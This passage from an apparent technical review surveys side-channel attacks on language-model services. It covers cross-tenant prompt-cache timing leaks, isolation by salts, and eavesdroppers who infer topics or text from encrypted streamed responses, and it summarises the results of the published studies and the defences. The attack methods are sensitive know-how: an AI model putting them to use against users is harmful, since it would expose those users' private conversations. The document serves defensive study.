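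The limit is looser for popular text. With 30 other accounts, the same saving is compatible with an ε of about 0.001, so the theorem doesn't rule out sharing widely used templates with little leakage about any one account. Sun and Xiao discuss a similar, older idea from cloud storage, in which the service shares a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. One probe then has an advantage of about one divided by the number of possible thresholds. But an attacker with enough accounts can send the text from all of them and force the service to share it. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send the text, they can detect the hit from the requests queued behind the victim's.

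The theorem applies to customers whose use stays within the rate limits assumed for attackers. It also depends on the earlier assumptions about victims, such as fixed answer lengths. It is an open question whether a provider could pass the benefit on to very large customers while hiding it from everyone else.

### A cache that leaks nothing

With ε = 0, the saving can still go to the provider. Sun and Xiao describe how to do this with a single copy of the engine. Next to the real engine, the provider runs a replica of its scheduler, which determines what each step would contain if customers never reused one another's text, without running the model. The real engine processes the same steps but skips work that is already in the cache, then waits until the replica's step would have ended. It releases answers, error messages and bills at the replica's times. Customers therefore see exactly what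 they would see without sharing, and the provider gets idle GPU time, which it can use to save energy or do its own work.

The proof requires exact timers and answers that never depend on which other requests the engine processes at the same time. vLLM 0.26 doesn't guarantee such answers. In an experiment with the matrix multiplications of an 8-billion-parameter model, the GPU ran faster after a pause, so steps after a cache hit were less likely to overrun their deadlines. With no safety margin, this revealed the hit with an advantage of 0.98. A margin of 5% hid the hit in one run. A second run with a different calibration still showed leaks of 0.19 to 0.57 at some margins between 3% and 7%, because the timers fired about 10 microseconds earlier or later depending on the idle time.

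The waiting also adds time to every step that might contain a hit, because the provider knows only approximately how long the skipped work would have taken and has to allow for the longest plausible time. If a full step takes 156 milliseconds and the uncertainty is 1%, each step loses about 1.6 milliseconds. After 44 steps, or 7 seconds, the losses equal the 68 milliseconds that one 1,024-token hit saves. Sun and Xiao's own estimates of this break-even time range from 0.4 to 50 seconds. A busy cache with many hits can still save more time than it loses, but the losses continue even when no hits occur. The method suits a provider that cares more about energy than about capacity.

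### When an account is the wrong boundary

Sun and Xiao recommend that providers who need isolation use salts. With the same assumptions about victims, salting per account prevents the cache from leaking anything from one account to another. However, an account is often not a single trust domain. Resellers are one example, and Sun and Xiao report finding relay services that merge their clients' identities. Applications create the same problem when they send all their users' requests through one developer account, as in Song and colleagues' test with uploaded documents. Even within one company, the legal department may need to keep its prompts from other teams.

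The provider can't see these boundaries, because only the reseller, the application or the company knows which requests belong together. Sun and Xiao therefore want providers to accept an isolation key with each request and use it as the salt. A reseller would send a different key for each client, and a company could use one for each team. Finer boundaries reduce reuse, and by the benefit theorem, no way of hiding the timing can restore it without leakage. If a provider still wants to share text across trust domains, Sun and Xiao say it should offer this as an explicit option and state the risk.

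If its provider hasn't added such a key, an application can put a different identifier at the start of each user's prompt, before the common instructions. *Governing the KV Cache* points out that this gives nearly the same isolation as a salt and loses the same cache reuse.

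## What encrypted, streamed responses reveal on the network

An observer who can only watch a user's internet traffic shares no cache, queue or chip with that user. The observer could be an internet provider, a café's Wi-Fi operator or someone who has taken over a router along the way. Salting cache keys, partitioning GPUs and even giving each customer a separate server don't prevent this leak, because the information escapes through the response the server sends to the intended user.

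### What encryption leaves visible

Web services encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which hides what a message contains but not how long it is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe the relationship as

size of the encrypted message = size of the original + a constant.

Anyone who carries the packets can also count them and record when each one passes.

Message sizes and timing reveal little if the service sends the whole answer at once. But most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so the user can start reading early. Suppose each word is one token and travels in its own message with 150 bytes of formatting. The words "You have influenza" then arrive as messages of 153, 154 and 159 bytes, ignoring spaces. The observer subtracts 150 and learns that the answer has three words of 3, 4 and 9 letters, and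 when the model produced each one.

| Source of the leak | What the observer measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Token length | Size of each message | The letters in each token |
| Number of output tokens | Count of messages, or total time | The length of the answer |
| Gaps between tokens | Arrival times | The model, the hardware and the load from other tenants |
| Speed-ups that depend on content | How many tokens arrive together | How predictable the text is |

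The wait before the first message is visible too, and a cached prompt shortens it.

### Token lengths and token counts

Many sentences have words of 3, 4 and 9 letters, so token lengths alone don't determine the text. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into likely sentences. It used the preceding sentences as context and had learned the target assistant's writing style. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%, and demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. (*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites 27% and 53% for the same attack.)

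The number of tokens leaks even without streaming, because a model produces tokens one at a time and the response time grows with their number. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this to identify the language a user was translating into. Tower, one of the three translation models they tested, needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. The observer calculates the answer's bytes per token and its length relative to the input, then compares both ratios with profiles of each language.

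With a server in Oregon and a client in Ohio, an observer who had only response times could identify the language with an average precision between 75.8% and 83.2% for the three models. Chinese and Russian were always recognisable, while precision for Spanish on Tower was only 51.8%. These results required 50 requests from the same user. With a single request, precision on Tower was 48.0%, even when the observer knew the exact token counts.

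The same researchers also studied models that sort texts into two classes and explain each decision. The explanations tend to be longer for one class, so an attacker can use the response time to guess the decision. Over the internet, the attack on GPT-4o identified the class correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The server's speed varied so much that the attackers had to send their own requests every minute to measure it. They also strengthened the signal by using prompts whose examples had longer explanations for one class. With neutral examples, the success rate on the open model Gemma 2 9B was only 63% to 67%, again with exact token counts.

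### How speculative decoding exposes the text

A model normally produces one token per run. In speculative decoding, a second, smaller model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in a single run, which is much faster than producing the same tokens one by one. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that token with its own and discards the rest. The small model then starts a new draft from there.

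Suppose an answer so far reads "You should see a", each word is one token and each draft has four:

| | The small model drafts | The large model sends | Tokens sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | doctor if you have | doctor if you notice | 4 |
| Second draft | any new symptoms today | jaundice | 1 |

The large model accepts three words of the first draft and none of the second, so the observer sees four tokens arrive together and then a single one. If the answer had been about a cold and continued with "any new symptoms", the second group would have been larger too. More predictable text tends to arrive in larger groups, so the sequence of group sizes depends on the text. An observer who knows which sequences the service usually produces for particular questions can guess the question without knowing the drafts.

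Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured the gaps between packets. They tested speculative decoding and related methods on open models. After several rounds of conversation, they could tell requests for medical advice from requests for coding help with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy.

The researchers also tested commercial services. In June 2023, GPT-4 answered easy and hard prompts equally fast, but the version released in April 2024 answered easy prompts twice as fast as hard ones, which suggests that OpenAI had introduced such a speed-up. On the ChatGPT website, an eavesdropper could distinguish medical from programming questions from the encrypted traffic of one answer, with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. They could also identify which of ten languages the user was writing in about half the time.

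Carlini and Nasr could at first tell two known prompts to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus apart only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which disturbed the timing. But each token added about 150 bytes of formatting, so the packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. After correcting for this, they were right every time. Timing attacks can also stop working. One on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month before its accuracy suddenly dropped to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

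An attacker who can also add text to the victim's prompts can learn more. Carlini and Nasr used this method to recover digits of a secret number in tests on open models.

Packet sizes are a more reliable signal than the gaps between packets because network delays don't change them. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 30 answers to each of 50 medical questions, then tried to identify which question had produced a new answer. Across four kinds of speculative decoding, they were right 77.6% to 100% of the time when the models' answers varied little, and 24% to 99.6% of the time when the answers varied more. Guessing would have been right 2% of the time. On a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client, packet sizes gave 77.6% accuracy and gaps gave 14.4%.

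These figures apply only when the observer has already recorded the exact question. When Wei and colleagues rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40%. They also trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases and counted a guess as correct if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the actual one. The classifier was then right 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for random guesses from that list.

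REST, one of the four methods, takes its drafts from a store of earlier conversations instead of a small model. A customer who sees several tokens arrive together learns that the phrase they form is in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours, so an operator should not fill such a store with private text.

### Finding a rare topic

Choosing among 2 or 50 known questions is much easier than finding the few relevant conversations in a whole network's traffic. *Whisper Leak* comes closest to testing the harder task. McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 commercial models 100 differently worded versions of the question of whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on wordings not used in training.

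The main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models and at least 71% for the rest.

They also estimated precision for traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. If r is the recall and f the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

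precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f).

McDonald and Bar Or report 100% precision for 17 models at a recall of up to 20%, but their test appears too small to establish precision that high. For four models, their precision estimate drops to 10.5% at a recall of 50%, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations. The 100% figures therefore evidently mean that a test of about this size had no false alarms. That result supports 95% confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.13%. At a rate of 0.13% and a recall of 20%, about 1.5% of the flagged conversations would be relevant.

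The true precision may be much higher, and an observer could wait until the same user triggers several alarms. But the experiment covered only one narrow topic, and many of the wordings would get almost the same answer. It also didn't specifically test questions about related subjects, such as tax evasion, which would probably cause more false alarms than questions about rainbows.

### Later work on text, models and agents

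Recovering text is harder than recognising a topic, but it is easier for an observer who can use the same application as the victim. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) first held their own conversations with medical and legal applications and recorded the traffic. For each victim, they found the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic and had a language model write an answer that fitted the victim's traffic. A second model guessed the prompt, and they repeated the process to refine both.

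They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. They count an attack as successful if the semantic similarity is at least 50%, so a "recovered" conversation can still contain wrong details. Conversations in a specialised application also resemble one another, which probably accounts for some of the similarity.

Traffic can also reveal which model a service runs. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models on their own server. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, and with 92% accuracy when there were 20 models. They also identified which of six kinds of task a prompt contained, such as summarising or writing code, with 67.4% accuracy from the answer's traffic alone. Using only the size of the encrypted prompt, they reached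 51.7%, because the kinds of prompt differed in length.

They also studied teams of AI agents working on one of ten kinds of task. An observer could identify the task from a single agent's traffic with 66.5% or 78% accuracy, depending on how the team was organised. The observer in these tests always knew the complete list of candidates and where each conversation began and ended. *Detecting Shadow AI*, which examines such methods as a way for companies to find unauthorised agents, notes that an observer also needs access to the network path and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider.

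### What hides the pattern

A service can pad its messages with extra bytes, combine several tokens into one message (batching), inject fake packets or send at a constant rate. The percentages below for Wei and colleagues measure how often the attack picks the right question out of 50. Those for McDonald and Bar Or are their combined score for GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Tested by | Cost | Success without and with the defence |
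|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 230 times as many bytes of text | 49% to 100%; 2% to 3% |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text | 49% to 100%; 4% to 27% |
| Batching over 20 steps | Wei and colleagues | Text appears later and in larger pieces | 49% to 100%; 9% to 52% |
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | Not reported | 97.5%; 92.9% |
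| Batches of five tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | Not reported | 98.2%; 94.8% |
| Injected packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 2 to 3 times the traffic | 98.1%; 93.3% |
| One token every 80 milliseconds | Carlini and Nasr | Under 10% more traffic, 4 to 13 ms delay per token | Not measured |

The 230-fold increase from fixed padding applies only to the text. If each message also has 150 bytes of formatting, as with Claude 3, the total grows less than eightfold. Padding every token to the same length adds less data but doesn't hide how many tokens arrive together. Wei and colleagues still recognised 40% to 80% of the questions on two systems with speculative decoding when this defence was in place.

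McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for their summary because it was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. A drop of four or five points may also matter more than it seems. In their main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud, but its estimated precision for rare conversations was only 2.3% at a recall of 10%. McDonald and Bar Or consider random padding probably sufficient against current attacks.

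Pouryousef and colleagues found that their classifier identified models as well as before when they removed either the size measurements or the timing measurements. They argue that hiding only sizes or only times would therefore leave the main signal intact. But the classifier still had the total size and duration of each burst of packets, which real padding or delays would change. The experiment shows that sizes and times carry overlapping information, but it doesn't show that padding would fail.

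Sending tokens at a constant rate hides the gaps between them, and padding them to a fixed size hides their lengths, but an observer can still see when the answer ends. To hide that too, the service would have to make every answer as long as the longest one it expects. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimate that this would increase average response time by 93% for Tower and about 13% for the other two translation models. Asking for a 60-word explanation reduced the attack's success on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but had no such effect on Gemma 2 9B.

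Providers have mostly chosen the defences with less overhead. Cloudflare added random padding in response to Weiss and colleagues' attack. After McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or didn't reply. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already batched tokens, probably for efficiency, yet the attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's models, which sent about four tokens at a time.

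Published accounts disagree about how widely providers pad streamed responses. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI now pads them, while *NetEcho*, from October 2025, describes padding only on OpenAI's chat website, not in its developer interface. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found full defences in only one of the seven common set-ups they examined. Many applications can't add padding themselves, because they would have to change the streaming format they receive from the provider.
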